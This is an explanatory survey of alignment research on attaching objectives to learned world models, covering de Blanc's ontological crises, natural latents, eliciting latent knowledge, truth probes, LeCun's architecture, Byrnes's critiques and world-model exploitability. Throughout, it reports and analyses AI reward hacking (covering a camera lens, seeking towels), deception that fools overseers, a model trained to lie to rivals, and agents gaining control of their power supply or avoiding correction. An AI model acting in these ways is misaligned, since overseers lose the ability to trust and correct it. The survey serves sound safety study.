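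*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal, would avoid the translation by looking for the person inside the AI's own world model. One program would identify the person there and work out how she behaves. Another would assign probabilities to utility functions defined on the AI's latent states, favouring simple functions on which few random policies would score higher than she does. The proposal says it is unclear, even in principle, how to identify the computations running in a neural network. It also raises the concern that the search could pick out chess programs or thermometers, which have simpler goals than people, and that a preference for simplicity could favour strange utility functions if the model's ontology is very different from ours.

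### Carrying a goal over to a new model

Finding the right variable once is not enough if the agent later replaces its model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose utility function is defined on the states of its old model. The new model has different states, so the agent cannot evaluate any plan until it translates the function, a problem de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

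His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the model receives an action, moves to a new state and produces an observation. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model, labelled 0, and the new one, labelled 1, have the same actions and observations.

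The method looks for a map $\phi$ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. A new state $j$ then gets the average utility of the old states it maps to:

$$U_1(j) = \sum_i \phi_{ij}\,U_0(i)$$

A second map, $\psi$, goes from old states to new ones. The two maps are good if either model can stand in for the other. Suppose we translate a new state into old ones, use the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back. This should give roughly what the new model predicts directly, and the two models should also expect similar observations:

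$$\psi\,T_0^x\,\phi \approx T_1^x, \qquad A_0\,\phi \approx A_1$$

The same should hold in the other direction. De Blanc measures the mismatches by KL divergence and uses a simple search program to adjust both maps and reduce the total divergence.

In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the search, with a second goal added for comparison:

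| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility if the goal was old cell 4 (right end) | Utility if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. The second goal is harder to translate because old cell 3 was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end, and these are now different cells. The map scores the first reading higher and gives half credit to the second. Nothing in the old model shows which one the designer meant.

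De Blanc observes that translating a state from either model to the other and back nearly recovers it. His figures support this for the old cells, but the middle cell of the new corridor returns to itself only 28% of the time. Four states cannot represent five cells separately, so some distinctions in the new model have no counterpart in the old one. The search also stopped at several different solutions from different starting points, even in this small example.

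De Blanc gives no map for his harder case, an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent defines temperature by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. He calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

Defining utility on percepts, meaning the agent's observations, avoids the problem entirely. The set of possible observation sequences stays the same when the model changes, so the utility function does not need to be translated. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises a reward contained in its input, works this way. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. The cleaning robot's camera objective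 would survive any change of model, but it would still reward covering the lens. Freezing a cost function does not give the same stability if its inputs are latent variables that keep changing.

### Variables that different learners share

Both problems would be easier if different learners tended to arrive at the same variables. An AI's model would then probably have a variable for the state of the room, since people's models do, and its next model would have one too. This is the hope behind Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, one agent's latent variable must be a function of another's.

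The assumptions are that both agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that each agent's latent variable fully explains the connection between them. This second condition, called mediation, means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once the latent's value is known. A natural latent also satisfies redundancy, which means that either part alone determines its value. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to satisfying both conditions. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and the detailed states of distant chunks are roughly independent given that temperature.

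If the first agent's latent variable is natural, it is a function of any latent variable that the second agent could use to explain the connection. Information that appears in both parts must pass through whatever explains the connection between them. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. The second agent could always use $X_1$ itself as its latent variable, just as the robot used the first photo.

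With one photo from each camera, the state of the room is not close to being a natural latent, because a single photo leaves 0.47 of its one bit uncertain. If each camera takes five photos with independent errors, either set of five leaves only about 0.04 bits of uncertainty. An approximate version of the theorem then implies that any variable the robot uses to explain the connection between the two sets leaves at most 0.09 bits of uncertainty about the room. For example, a robot whose latent variable is just one camera's five photos has nearly all the information about whether the room is clean.

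The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but the agents still have to find it. The theorem does not apply if they disagree about the observations, and some parts of the world have no natural latent connecting them. It also doesn't cover everything people value. Wentworth's essay gives the example of hoping that someone who went missing ten years ago has lived happily. If that person's happiness leaves no trace in anything we observe, it fails the redundancy condition. A successful deception also removes the traces that would reveal it. These are the cases in which an objective on latent variables was supposed to do better than one on observations.

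### Whether networks really converge

The main experimental support for convergence comes from comparing trained networks. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks improve, their internal representations become more alike, even if some learned from images and others from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers don't agree on what the representations converge to.

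Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measured it. Wider networks can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks can also score higher, because they have more layers to compare and researchers usually report the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the image-text pairs and counted only similarity above the level that the shuffled data produced.

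They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure of shared neighbours, which counts how many of an item's ten closest items are the same in both networks. More capable networks therefore match more closely in which items are close together, but not in how far apart they are.

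In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply that the agreement is not only local. They linked all the items in each network's representation with the shortest possible set of connections and counted the connections that two networks shared. The count also generally rose with capability after the same correction. Agreement about distances was much weaker, both between neighbours and across the whole set.

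World models show some convergence too. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the effects of actions in five simulated tasks, using different frozen image encoders. In most tasks, the predictors built on the SigLIP and MAE encoders became more similar during training to the one built on DINOv2. The predictor built on ResNet, an older convolutional encoder, did not clearly do so.

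Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only small adapters between them. In a simple maze, every combination reached the goal in 72% to 90% of attempts. In a harder task called Wall, the DINOv2 and SigLIP models succeeded in 90% and 86% of attempts on their own, and the two ways of combining them succeeded in 62% and 64%. Combinations that began with MAE layers almost always failed at Wall. Different world models can therefore share information useful for planning, but how much they share depends on the models and the task.

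Similarity between networks' representations does not establish what those representations refer to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the similarity measures behind the Platonic hypothesis can't resolve the disjunction problem. If an internal state responds both to real dirt and to pictures of dirt, the measures can't determine whether it represents dirt, pictures of dirt, or either one. Networks trained on ordinary photographs might all group the photographs in the same way without any network distinguishing a clean room from a convincing image of one.

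Information that different models share may also have little effect on what they do. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a classifier used the internal activity of different language models to judge with 66% accuracy whether their answers were correct. But removing the relevant activity changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' predictions.

### What the model knows and what a person would believe

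Instead of looking for a variable, developers could train the system to answer questions about the world in human terms. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this option with an imaginary security system that protects a diamond. A learned predictor takes camera images and a plan, which is a series of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. The system searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people, but some of these plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

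A predictor that correctly forecasts the video after such tampering must represent the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" It is trained on examples from simple situations where people are sure of the answer.

Two different reporters would get every one of these examples right. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts, for example by checking whether the diamond's position is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video to predict what a person who saw them would believe. The reporters give different answers only when the video would fool a person, and those are the cases the developers need answers about. If a person mislabels some of the examples, training favours the human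 simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes. Demski's bridge-building classifier might similarly learn how people label situations instead of what a bridge is.

Better training data would help only up to a point. Someone who had tampered with the camera could correctly label the result, even if other people would miss the trick. But a reporter could match those labels by simulating a person who thinks of every trick that a human could. The predictor might still represent a trick that no human would understand. AI assistants could help people understand more of the predictor's model, but training them might take much more computation than training the predictor did. People could even adopt the predictor's model as their own, but it might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber".

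Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider penalties that might make training choose the direct translator:

| What the penalty discourages | Why it might help | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | In a large enough predictor, translation could be even more complex |
| Computation | The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done | Simulating a person may be cheaper if the training questions are easy |
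| Use of variables the predictor computes late | The simulator seems to need the finished video | What a person will believe can be settled before what is true |
| Working with many different predictors | The simulator needs only the video, so it works with most of them | It could check for the expected predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |

In the third counterexample, a robber tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once he controls the camera, people are certain to see a diamond, but it is not yet certain whether he will steal it. A reporter that answers as soon as it can will say that the diamond is safe.

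These counterexamples are imaginary. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can think of any plausible case where it fails, because they want one that works however capable the system becomes. They find it plausible that simple training would produce an honest reporter in practice, and they leave the penalty on computation open for further research.

The last penalty also shows why the correct reporter is harder to keep. A direct translator might detect a diamond by checking whether two particular variables in the predictor are equal, so its answers may become meaningless after an update changes either of them. A human simulator reads only the video, so, like de Blanc's percepts, it survives a change of model, but it does so without using the model's knowledge of the world.

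### Testing probes for the truth

Researchers can test some of these ideas in language models by training probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect whether a statement is true. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that these probes generalise reasonably well with limited supervision and suggests they may be a promising way to elicit latent knowledge. But it identifies the main challenge as finding patterns that hold for questions people cannot check.

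Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, tested what a probe learns when two variables fit its training examples equally well. In each round of a game, the prompt tells a language model a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. The true bit and the required answer always match for allies and always differ for rivals, so a probe trained only on ally rounds could learn to track either one.

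Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Google's Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals in every test round. He then measured how often a probe scored a round with bit 1 higher than a round with bit 0, where guessing would give 0.5. In the rival rounds, a probe trained only on ally rounds got 0.006, meaning it ranked almost every pair backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of round got 1.000 on the same internal activity. The ally-only probe was behaving as a detector of the required answer, so its low score did not mean that the model had stopped representing the truth.

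Training only on allies did not always have this effect. Two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit's value produced scores of 0.815 and 0.969. So the labels allowed both outcomes, as they did for the two reporters.

The experiment has several limits. The better probe had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have just read a stored copy of it. None of the models tested lied reliably when they had to work out the bit themselves. The remedy also requires examples in which the model lies and the tester knows the truth. For the diamond, these would be correctly labelled cases of tampering that fool a person watching the video. Nobody could supply such examples for tricks that no human understands.

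Jayabahu also found that retraining a probe can make it less reliable. He gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B several different instructions to deceive rivals, without changing the model. For one of these instructions, a newly trained probe scored 0.080 in the rival rounds, while a probe kept from an earlier instruction scored 0.986. Both were perfectly accurate in the ally rounds, so an engineer who checked only those rounds could not have told which probe to trust.

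## Planning systems that attach a cost or preference to a world model

These experiments applied probes to models that were already trained. An engineer could instead design a system around its world model and decide in advance where the objective attaches to it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, places a fixed cost function alongside the model. In active inference, a neuroscience theory of perception and action, the objective is a probability distribution within the model. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is looking for reward functions that depend partly on what the agent is thinking.

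### LeCun's architecture

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent with six modules. The perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor readings. The world model predicts how that state would change under a proposed series of actions. The cost module gives each state a number, which LeCun compares to discomfort, and the actor searches for actions that keep this number low. A short-term memory stores past states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

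The cost has two parts, an intrinsic cost and a critic. Engineers hard-wire the intrinsic cost, and training never changes it. It might be high near extreme heat or when the battery runs low, and low when the robot stands up or perceives joy in people nearby. The critic is a network that learns to predict future intrinsic costs. Training retrieves past states from memory, compares the critic's predictions with the intrinsic costs that followed, and adjusts the critic to reduce the error.

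Slides that LeCun (2022) showed at a colloquium in April of that year add up the cost along the whole predicted path. If $M$ is the world model, $IC$ the intrinsic cost and $TC$ the critic, the actor looks for the actions $a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}$ that minimise

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \left[IC(s_t) + TC(s_t)\right], \qquad s_{t+1} = M(s_t, a_t)$$

As a made-up example of one planning step, suppose the cleaning robot is 2 metres from a spill and a person is standing beside the spill. The actor proposes moving $a$ metres forward. The world model predicts that $2 - a$ metres will remain, and the task cost is the square of that distance. A safety cost of $a^2$ penalises moving towards the person. The total cost is $(2-a)^2 + a^2$. The actor starts at $a = 0$, where the slope is −4, so a longer move would lower the total. With a step size of 0.1, it revises the plan to 0.4 metres, then 0.64, and eventually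 settles at 1. The robot carries out the first part of this plan, takes another image and plans again.

Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, contrast this kind of planning with reinforcement learning. The planning agent knows its cost function and can calculate how the cost changes with each action, so it doesn't have to try a plan to find out the plan's cost.

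Longer tasks need several levels of planning. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes how a higher level plans in abstract steps, which become subgoals for the level below. The article also lists what LeCun had yet to work out, including exactly how to train the critic and the configurator.

### Why LeCun calls it steerable and safe

*Objective-Driven AI*, a Harvard lecture by LeCun (2024), describes systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". A task cost measures how far the predicted state is from the goal, so someone can redirect the system by changing the goal. Guardrail costs are fixed terms that are supposed to ensure safety, and they apply to every predicted state at every level of planning. For a trip from New York to Paris, the top-level planner would minimise the distance to Paris and the next level down would minimise the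 distance to the airport, both with guardrails.

He argues that language models can't have this kind of control. If each word has a probability $e$ of making the answer incorrect, an answer of $n$ words is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. With $e = 0.01$, that is 37% for 100 words and under 1% for 500. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent, and a model that checks and revises its work can recover from them.

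Guardrails that are added to the total as costs discourage actions but do not forbid them. In the spill example, the safety cost made the robot stop after moving 1 metre towards the person. If the task cost were nine times as large, the robot would stop after 1.8 metres. The protection therefore depends on the relative sizes of the costs, and an engineer has to choose sizes that also work in untested situations.

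In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun argues that a world model lets a system plan in situations it has never faced, whereas a language model needs training for every situation it may face. He expects AI systems to work like a staff of research assistants and says "we will still be their boss". His argument for world models is mainly about competence. A planner that correctly predicts a new state still needs a cost function that values that state correctly, and the conversation does not discuss guardrail costs. Manyika points out that searching for a plan requires an objective, which scientists often lack when they are exploring. LeCun answers that future systems could explore by taking actions whose outcomes they cannot predict well.

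Existing planners tend to use simpler objectives. According to *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025), the cost is typically the distance between the predicted state and the goal state. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a learned critic estimates how many steps separate a latent state from an encoded goal, and the planner applies it only to the last state of each plan. A critic used this way can't penalise damage done earlier in the plan unless the damage is still visible in the final state.

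### The errors a planner would look for

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the safety of LeCun's design depends on an intrinsic cost that nobody knows how to write. Some of the drives LeCun suggests could work against human control. If the intrinsic cost penalizes a low battery and the robot predicts that people may not recharge it, the robot can lower its expected cost by gaining control of its power supply. Byrnes sees the same problem with pain and curiosity. He argues that removing these drives would not be enough, because an agent with almost any long-term goal, such as designing a better solar cell, benefits from having resources and staying switched on.

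LeCun's paper mentions social drives only briefly, so Byrnes guesses how engineers would build them. They might pay people to watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. The engineers would then train a classifier on these ratings, freeze it and make it part of the intrinsic cost. Byrnes points out that this classifier might give an excellent score to a room of people strapped to beds and drugged until they thank the robot.

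The classifier has to generalise from the rated frames to whatever the robot perceives later, and the critic has to generalise from past costs to plans that nobody has tried. Both would be generalising to inputs that the planner selected for their low predicted cost, so the search favours their errors, as it does with reward models. Some made-up costs show how the two errors differ:

| Plan | Intrinsic cost if carried out | Critic's prediction |
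|---|---|---|
| Help someone carry boxes | 3 | 3 |
| Watch a doctored film of happy people | 0 | 0 |
| Try a new procedure that injures someone | 9 | 0 |

The robot prefers the last two plans to helping. The film exploits errors in the frozen classifier, and the critic's prediction about it is accurate, whereas the new procedure exploits errors in the critic. Experience would correct the critic's estimate of the procedure after the injury, but it would only confirm the high value the critic gives the film.

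Byrnes expects such an agent to end up with strange motivations that nobody could predict. A penalty for unfamiliar plans might help, but he thinks the obvious versions would also stop the agent from learning and inventing things. His argument is theoretical and addresses his own reconstruction of a design that LeCun only sketched. He allows that the problem may be solvable, since people have some mechanism that makes most of them care about others.

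### Reading latent variables instead of images

One commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the intrinsic cost takes latent variables as input rather than raw images. LeCun's paper supports this by describing the input as the estimated state of the world or a predicted future state. A doctored film would then lower the cost only if the world model wrongly represented it as real people. Because the cost depends on the world model's estimates, it is an intermediate objective rather than an external one.

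Byrnes replied that this might make the classifier's errors less serious but would make the labels harder to get. People can rate an image, but a latent state also reflects how the system is interpreting the scene. He gave the example of someone who feels physically good but is psychologically distressed. The right rating might depend on which of these the system is representing, and the raters could not tell. The latent state may also omit the distress, in which case a cost function could not penalise it. Meta AI explains that the encoder in LeCun's design can drop details that are hard to predict.

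Byrnes also asked how the cost could remain fixed while the latent variables continue to change through learning. Suppose a model has two variables, $z_1$ for dirt and $z_2$ for brightness, and the frozen cost is $z_1$. Further training might gradually exchange their roles. The rest of the model would adjust, so its predictions would be just as good, but the frozen cost would now penalise bright rooms. In general, if an invertible map $Q$ turns the old variables into new ones, $z' = Qz$, a cost $c(z)$ keeps its meaning only if engineers replace it with

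$$c'(z') = c(Q^{-1}z')$$

LeCun wanted the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that behaviour would not drift. But if the world model is updated while the cost stays fixed, the two no longer match, and this mismatch makes behaviour drift. Freezing the world model as well, as *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* does during planning, avoids the mismatch for as long as the model stays frozen. Translating the cost after each update would mean solving a version of de Blanc's problem every time.

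Another commenter proposed changing the upper levels of the world model only between versions, and perhaps very little over any five-year period, so that people and the monitoring software could keep up. Separate networks would translate latent states into text for people to read. The drawback is that the agent couldn't revise its high-level picture of the world when it discovered something important.

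The same commenter's modified design adds an "altruism controller", which tracks how much of each plan's cost comes from social drives and how much from drives such as saving power. The right balance depends on the level of planning. Saving power can reasonably dominate when the robot moves an arm, but people's well-being should dominate when it plans a day. If the balance is unusual for the context, the controller triggers planning at a higher level or reconfigures the actor. The commenter accepts that the controller could fail and that the robot might tamper with it. The controller also checks only the balance between the drives, so it would have no basis for flagging the plan to drug people, which scores very well on the social drives.

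### Preferences as expectations

Active inference grew out of the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It has no separate cost module. The agent's world model gives a probability $Q(o \mid \pi)$ to each observation $o$ under a plan $\pi$, and a second distribution $\tilde P(o)$ gives high probabilities to the observations that the designer wants. The agent treats these as observations it expects to make, then acts so that they come true. It chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy:

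$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[-\ln \tilde P(o)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(Q(s \mid o, \pi)\,\|\,Q(s \mid \pi)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the expected surprise, which is large when the plan leads to observations with a low preferred probability. The second is the expected information gain, or how much the observation would change the agent's beliefs about the hidden state $s$. An agent may therefore gather information even when doing so has no other benefit.

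Suppose a cleaning robot gives a preferred probability of 0.9 to an image of a clean room and 0.1 to an image of a dirty one. It thinks the room is equally likely to be clean or dirty, and its camera is accurate unless something covers the lens. The last column shows the result if the designer puts the same preferences on the room itself:

| Plan | Chance of a clean image | Expected surprise | Information gain | $G$, preferences on images | $G$, preferences on the room |
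|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean thoroughly | 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Clean quickly | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Only look | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Hold a picture of a clean floor over the lens | 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

The picture scores exactly as well as thorough cleaning when the robot's preferences are over images, but no better than only looking when they are over the room. In the first case, the information term does not prevent the deception, because a robot that expects to clean thoroughly also learns nothing from its final image. Active inference therefore still requires a choice between an external and a model-based objective, even though it calls the objective a belief.

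Proponents see a difference in kind between this and reward, since the agent receives no reward signal and simply acts to fulfil its expectations. But any reward function $r(o)$ can become a preference:

$$\tilde P(o) = \frac{e^{r(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{r(o')}}, \qquad \ln \tilde P(o) = r(o) - \text{constant}$$

Minimising expected surprise is then the same as maximising expected reward. In the example, the preferred probabilities give a clean image a reward $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, higher than that of a dirty one. Designers of ordinary reinforcement-learning agents can also add a bonus for information.

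Some practical differences remain. Quick cleaning scores better than thorough cleaning in the table because it produces clean images 90% of the time, exactly as often as the preferences specify. An agent that only maximised the reward would clean thoroughly. Multiplying all rewards by ten does not change what a reward maximiser does, but it raises the preferred odds in the example from 9:1 to about 3.5 billion:1. The information gain hardly matters at those odds, so the robot cleans thoroughly.

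A preference distribution can also penalise outcomes the engineer forgot to list, such as lava, whereas a reward function effectively gives them a value of zero. Preferred probabilities have to add up to 1, so an engineer might reserve 0.001 for anything not on the list. The surprise for lava would then be 6.9, and the robot would take a long detour to avoid it. The robot would avoid unlisted gold too, and the penalty would apply to lava only if the robot recognised it as something new. An engineer could write the same penalty into a reward function, but a preference distribution makes it a natural default.

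Putting preferences and predictions in one model also creates a risk that learning may confuse them. Suppose the robot updated its preferences as it updates ordinary probabilities, treating the original 9 to 1 ratio as ten past observations. If 40 of the next 50 images were dirty, the preferred probability of a clean image would fall from 0.9 to 0.32. Designers can prevent this by fixing the preferences, but fixed preferences over latent variables face the same mismatch as LeCun's frozen cost.

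### Rewards that depend on the agent's thoughts

Byrnes's work concerns "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical form of artificial general intelligence that learns a world model and a critic roughly as he thinks the brain does. In *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025), he calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. He argues that almost all published reward functions are of this kind and that they eventually lead to deception. A penalty for lying looks the same in training as a penalty for getting caught lying, and the agent gets more reward if it learns only to avoid getting caught.

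A non-behaviorist reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. Byrnes gives the example of a person who is afraid of spiders. Evolution could produce a detector for a big spider in view, but not for one that is nearby and out of sight. If only the detector triggered the unpleasant signal, the person would learn to stop it by closing their eyes. Byrnes proposes that the brain also has a predictor, which learns from cases where the spider is visible and then responds to related thoughts. Believing that a spider is nearby would then be unpleasant even with closed eyes.

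The predictor must not learn from misleading observations. Suppose engineers gave the cleaning robot a predictor that reads its world model and penalises the robot by 1 when that model represents the room as dirty. With the lens covered, the camera detects no dirt. If each such observation reduced the penalty by 10%, it would fall to 0.12 after 20 steps, and the robot would have learned to ignore dirt it can't see. To keep working, the predictor must stop learning while the lens is covered.

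Byrnes suggests in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) that human compassion works in a similar way. Simple detectors for faces and voices tell the brain when another person is present. A predictor of other people's feelings learns only at those times, but it also responds to thoughts about people who are absent. Byrnes imagines a supernatural being that offers him a bubble tea for his spouse if he lets it destroy a planet of peaceful aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever find out, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant.

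Byrnes considers such rewards necessary if developers use reinforcement learning at all, but not sufficient. Curiosity rewards, for example, also depend on the agent's internal state, but he thinks they make misalignment worse. His account of the brain is a hypothesis, and he says it oversimplifies. One commenter doubted that innate compassion has so large an influence, since for most of history people lived alongside slaves without moral objections. The commenter attributed much of the change in attitudes to culture and explicit reasoning. Rewards based on an agent's thoughts may also teach it to avoid thoughts that trigger penalties, much as people avoid thinking about suffering they could prevent.

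### Whether to keep updating an agent's desires

Byrnes separates learning about the world from learning what to want. An agent has to continue the first to be useful. The second usually works by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the critic's value $V$ for a state $s$ after the agent receives a reward $r$ and moves to state $s'$:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\right]$$

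Each update moves the critic's values closer to the returns defined by the reward function, including any mistakes in it. The original cleaning robot earned 1 for every step on which the camera showed no dirt, and it expected a return of about 82 from cleaning. Suppose its lens has never been covered, so the critic gives that state a value of 0, and then a towel falls on it. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the value of being covered passes 82 after about 1,700 steps. The critic then values being covered more than cleaning, which gives the robot a reason to look for towels.

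Engineers could prevent this by switching off the second kind of learning before the accident. But a robot that had learned to scrub under desks rather than to seek dirt would then keep scrubbing under desks. Byrnes says reward hacking occurs when continued updates make the agent's desires worse, and goal misgeneralisation occurs when necessary updates don't happen.

Machine-learning engineers often stop training early to prevent a network from fitting noise. Byrnes doubts that this would work here, because it depends on the network learning the intended goal before the loopholes. He sees no reason why "don't be misleading" should be simpler than "don't get caught being misleading". The network may even learn the latter first, since it is more directly connected to how people react.

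Byrnes therefore considers ways to block only some updates. Developers could find a concept such as "human flourishing" in the agent's world model, give it a very high value in the critic, and prevent any later desire from outweighing it. This requires them to solve the pointers problem. Byrnes proposed a version of this approach in 2023 but has since become more pessimistic about it. Alternatively, the agent might avoid situations that would change its desires, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes so that he won't become addicted. This is useful if the agent's desires are already good, but if they are bad, it prevents the developers from correcting them.

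Whether updates continue also affects how predictable the agent is. If they continue for long enough, people can predict its behavior by working out which strategies would score well under the reward function, although a capable agent may find strategies that nobody thought of. If updates stop, the agent's desires depend on what it happened to learn first, on the network's inductive biases and perhaps on the random seed. Byrnes calls this a minor problem compared with how the agent later applies its concepts to new situations.

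A concept such as "human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations, and these can conflict in an unfamiliar case. Byrnes's example is whether it would be good to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. A person would consult their own moral reactions. An agent whose desires no longer update has no such reactions to consult, so it might form a preference almost at random or reject every option. People may underestimate this risk because they use "flourishing" partly as a synonym for "good". When they ask whether a new situation counts as flourishing, they draw on all of their own moral judgement, which the agent does not have.

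Some researchers hope to find goals precise enough to keep their meaning even as the agent's picture of the world changes. Byrnes doesn't dismiss this, but he knows of no concept that is precise in every future the agent could bring about, safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly, and useful for defending society against other dangerous AI systems. He offers no plan for choosing which updates to block. Some researchers expect the resulting failures to cause human extinction, while others expect a future that is merely worse than it could have been.

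## How planning exploits errors in a learned world model

Even an agent with exactly the right objective has to predict which plans will achieve it. Suppose an agent must choose between two plans. It values both outcomes correctly, and its world model is right about plan A but far too hopeful about plan B:

| Plan | Value if it succeeds | True chance | Predicted chance | True average | Predicted average |
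|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90% | 90% | 9 | 9 |
| B | 100 | 1% | 15% | 1 | 15 |

The agent chooses B, expects 15, and gets 1 on average. If the model had put B's chance of success at 8%, it would still have been badly wrong, but the agent would have chosen A. An error does harm only when it changes the choice. Searching through many plans makes a harmful error more likely, because the search tends to select plans that the model overrates, just as best-of-$N$ sampling tends to select responses that a reward model overrates.

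### Reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns this idea into a definition. A transition model $T$ gives the probability of each next state after each action, and $J_T(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ if the environment follows $T$. The reward function stays fixed. The true model $T$ and a learned model $\hat T$ are exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

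$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi)$$

Plans A and B fit this definition. It has the same form as Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable rewards, except that the two rankings come from different models instead of different reward functions.

As with rewards, the theorems exclude trivial models, which predict the same return for every policy, and equivalent models, which rank all policies identically. The first theorem shows that any two non-trivial models that are not equivalent are exploitable on the set of all non-stationary policies, which can change their rule from one time step to the next.

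Like the proof for reward functions, this one relies on mixtures of policies. Suppose the model puts B's chance of success at only 5%, and the agent can also do nothing, which is worth 0. The model now ranks the three options correctly, with A first and doing nothing last. But the agent could also follow A with probability 0.3 and otherwise do nothing. That mixture is worth 2.7, which is more than B's true value of 1 but less than the 5 the model predicts for B, so the model again gets the ranking wrong, placing B above the mixture.

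Stationary policies, which choose actions from the current state alone, are harder to analyse. The return is a weighted sum of the rewards, but a wrong transition probability also affects every later step. The paper handles this by showing that the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. As with two reward functions, if the true and predicted returns rise fastest in different directions at some policy, a small change to that policy can raise one and lower the other. If the directions agree throughout even a small region, the two models must rank all policies identically, because the returns are ratios of polynomials.

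Any two non-trivial, non-equivalent models are therefore exploitable on any policy set that contains an open set, such as the set of all stationary policies. The theorem on hackable rewards is a special case of the same argument. Neither theorem shows how often or how badly planners go wrong.

### Wrong models and wrong rewards

Any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. Suppose a faulty model makes an agent prefer policy $\pi'$ to $\pi$, although $\pi$ is better. An agent with a perfect model would have the same preference if a different reward function scored each state-action pair by how much more often $\pi'$ visits it than $\pi$ does. An observer who sees only that the agent prefers $\pi'$ therefore cannot tell whether its model or its goal is wrong.

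Some reward hacking cannot be reproduced by errors in a world model. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and its owner wants it to press the green one at every step, but it receives reward for pressing the red one. It hacks the reward by pressing red. No error in a world model could make a machine with the right reward do this, because its return depends only on which button it presses, not on what happens next.

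Limiting the agent to a few policies doesn't rule out exploitation either, since plans A and B alone were enough to produce it. For reward functions, a finite policy set usually guarantees that some proxy ranks the policies differently from the true reward without contradicting it. The paper shows that world models have no such guarantee. In a version of its counterexample, a robot starts in the office or the kitchen with equal probability and earns 1 per step for vacuuming in the office or mopping in the kitchen. It has three policies: use the right tool in each room, use the wrong tool in each room, or vacuum everywhere.

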